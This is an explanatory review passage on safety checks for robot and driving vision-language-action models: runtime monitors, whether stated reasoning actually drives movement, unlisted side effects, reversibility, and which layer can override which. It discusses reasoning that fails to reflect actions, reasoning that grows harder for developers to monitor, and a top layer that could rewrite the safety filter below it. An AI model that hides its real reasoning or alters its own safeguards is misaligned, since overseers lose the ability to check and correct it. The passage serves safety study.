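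Qin and colleagues used simulations to test checks made after a plan has been approved. Their separate layer intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. When a change in conditions made a task unsafe partway through, systems that checked only beforehand always carried on, while the full scheme carried on in 22.2 per cent of cases. These figures support continuing to check during execution, but they are weak evidence of how well a real robot would detect violations. The simulated monitor detected 61.3 per cent of them mainly because the group had set its average sensitivity to 60 per cent. The group also proves that no action can bypass the check, because the system has only one route to its actuators, but does not prove that the check gives correct results.

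### When written reasoning doesn't determine the movement

A check on a written plan is useful only if the machine then does what the plan says. Many vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before they output a movement, so the reasoning can be checked first. But the network that produces the movement also receives the camera images, and may rely on those instead of the written reasoning.

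Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Do What You Say* that a robot model's text plans for familiar simulated tasks were always correct, and that most failures came from movements that didn't follow the plans. For example, the model might write that it will pick up the soup but grasp the cream cheese instead. Their method, SEAL, generates up to ten candidate series of movements, simulates where each would lead and has a vision-language model compare the predicted final image with the plan. The robot carries out the first series that passes. With an unfamiliar camera angle and background, SEAL raised the success rate to 45 per cent, more than 17 points above the next best method.

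SEAL had the advantage of predicting each outcome with the same simulator that ran the test. A real robot would need a learned world model, whose predictions would contain errors. Because SEAL compares only the first and last pictures, it could also approve a movement that knocks over a glass and hides it from view. SEAL makes a robot follow its plan more closely even when the plan is dangerous.

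Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four driving models by changing only their reasoning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measuring how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, because a model might react to any change of wording, and expressed the result as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras.

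Changing the content of Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning moved its driving path 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. For AutoVLA on its usual type of scene, the figure was between about 0.5 and 8 per cent. Deleting AutoVLA's reasoning, or replacing it with rows of full stops, moved the path more than changing its content did.

The group also compared each model's stated direction with its path, without editing anything. AutoVLA did much better here, with its path matching its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in 71 of 155, which is no better than a coin toss. Some of Alpamayo's mismatches may come from the measurement, which used only where the path ended, so a car that nudged left on a right-hand bend would still count as going right.

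AutoVLA's results show why a match between a model's stated reasoning and the car's path is weak evidence that the reasoning controls the path. The two may match because both depend on the same images, in which case correcting the reasoning would have little effect on the car.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried correcting a model's reasoning while the model was generating it. A second network estimated whether the text was heading for an error and, if so, steered the choice of words. With Alpamayo 1.5, the share of reasoning that another language model rated correct rose from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the number with a collision fell from 46 to 32. Over all 888 drives, it fell only from 144 to 136, so six more of the easier drives had a collision, though that increase could be due to chance.

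The same method improved the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, but not its behaviour. The accuracy of its statements about whether the arm was holding something rose from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, while its success rate over 1,509 attempts stayed at about 78 per cent. In a smaller test, the model succeeded in 86 of 100 attempts with its own reasoning, 89 with correct reasoning and 90 with gibberish.

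Other experiments found a much stronger effect. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave DeepThinkVLA a wrong instruction along with the reasoning it had written for the right one. The reasoning restored 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the wrong instruction. The two results are compatible if the reasoning mainly determines which object the arm handles. When the instruction was wrong, only the reasoning identified the right object. In the test by Karnik and colleagues, the instruction was right and the model already named the correct object 94 per cent of the time, so better reasoning could add little.

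*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that replacing a model's reasoning text cut the score for its navigation decisions from 72 to 12 per cent, but raised the average error of its planned path only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. The replacement therefore affected the decisions much more than the path.

Training can tie reasoning and movement more closely. *ARC* (2026), a training method unrelated to the ARC-AGI-3 games, uses written reasoning that links each action to the effect it should have. The part of the network that produces movements had relied mostly on the images, but after this training it gave more weight to the text. In *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the consistency between a driving model's reasoning and its actions from 62 to 97 per cent.

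Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that this kind of consistency is necessary but not sufficient to show that reasoning determines the action, because a model could choose the action first and then write a reason that fits. To find out, an experimenter has to change the reasoning or the scene. For example, a model that changes lanes because of a fallen tree should stay in its lane when someone edits the tree out of the picture. They trained a driving model with rewards for reasoning that matched the scene and followed from one step to the next, and it responded 1.6 times as well to such edits as a leading model did.

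Designers can also check a system's output without examining its reasoning. The monitors in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compare a car's stated manoeuvre with its planned path and flag any mismatch. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that training for consistency only encourages it, and that guarantees still come mainly from rule-based programs outside the model. One such program, a barrier filter, works equally well whether or not the car's stated reasoning reflects how it chose its action.

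This matters for software agents too, because developers read their reasoning for signs of trouble. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. If this continues, checks that rely on reading an agent's reasoning will become less reliable as agents become more capable. A rule about which files a command may change doesn't have this weakness, because it applies to the command itself.

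### Consequences that the check leaves out

A machine can cause harm even when it follows an approved plan exactly. A check covers only the consequences that someone has written into its rules or that a model can predict. In one DESPITE task, a robot has to clean a television. The benchmark prefers spraying the cleaning fluid to pouring it onto a rag, which seems harmless but can soak the rag enough to drip onto the screen. The checking program catches this risk only because the task's description includes it. In a real home, the same program would have no rule about rags unless someone had thought to add one.

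*SafeMind* suggests that a comprehensive enough database of rules could make safety nearly perfect, but such a database is hard to complete because actions have indirect effects. A robot that moves a box also moves whatever is inside it, uncovers the floor beneath and may block a door. Each of these effects is easy to state, but nobody can list them all for every object in a house. Researchers who describe actions in logic have struggled with this difficulty, called the *ramification problem*, for decades.

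Harm can also come from a combination of permitted steps. Each of ten boxes may be allowed in a corridor even though together they block the fire exit. In software, an agent with permission to delete old files and to cancel a backup service may lose the only copy of a file by doing both. A check on the whole plan can catch harm that checks on single commands miss, but only if its rules cover the combined effect of the steps.

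A world model could predict side effects that nobody listed, and a program could then compare the predicted result with what people want. This helps most when the check uses a different model from the planner. If they share one, the check will overrate the same plans that the planner overrates.

Some harm will get past any check, so it also matters whether the machine can undo it. Feng and colleagues treat the ability to recover as a separate part of safety because many physical actions are irreversible. An agent can restore a deleted file from a backup, but a robot can't unspill bleach on a carpet. Designers can therefore require more evidence before an irreversible action than before an easily reversed one, which is why Qin and colleagues label each skill with how to roll it back.

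### Which layer has the last word

The ACE framework and runtime assurance place final authority at opposite ends of the system. In ACE, the top layer, which holds the moral principles, may overrule or alter any other layer. In runtime assurance, a simple mechanism near the motors can overrule everything above it, however sophisticated.

The argument for the low mechanism is that people can verify it. An engineer can prove that a barrier filter keeps a robot away from a wall, given correct sensor readings and a known braking distance. No comparable proof exists that a language model will interpret "reduce suffering" correctly in every situation. The low mechanism also responds within milliseconds and, like the lower layers of Brooks's robots, keeps running if everything above it fails. However, Brooks let higher layers replace most commands from lower ones, while runtime assurance lets the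 low mechanism replace commands from above.

ACE's defenders can reply that simple mechanisms are safe only in the situations their designers foresaw. A robot with a fixed rule against touching people couldn't pull a child out of the road. Only a part of the system that understands the situation could recognise that breaking the rule would do less harm than following it.

Automatic overrides in aircraft have both contributed to crashes and prevented them. In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, a fairly simple automatic function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor, while the pilots fought to raise it. The crashes killed 346 people. The F-16 fighter has a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, for instance because the pilot has blacked out, and it has saved more than ten pilots. It acts only at the last moment,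 and the pilot can override it. To be safe, even a simple automatic override therefore needs reliable sensors and a workable way for people to overrule it.

Much of the dispute disappears if having the last word means only being able to stop something. The top layer can block a task on moral grounds, the low mechanism can block a movement that is too fast, and the robot acts only when neither does, so neither has to overrule the other. This works as long as stopping is safe. When it isn't, as with the child in the road, a veto from either layer can leave the robot standing still while someone gets hurt, so the designer has to decide in advance which layer can override the other.

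It matters who can change the rules as well as who applies them. If ACE's top layer can alter any layer below it, and the barrier filter is in one of those layers, the filter has final control over actions only until the top layer rewrites it. Qin and colleagues avoid this by keeping the rules outside the agent, where people can change them without modifying the agent's model.

Which end of the system should decide also depends on what the limit concerns. The low-level mechanism is better at limiting force, speed and distance, because sensors can measure them hundreds of times a second. A slower part of the system has to judge whether a child might later reach a knife, since no sensor measures that, and it must refuse before the robot puts the knife down and leaves the room.
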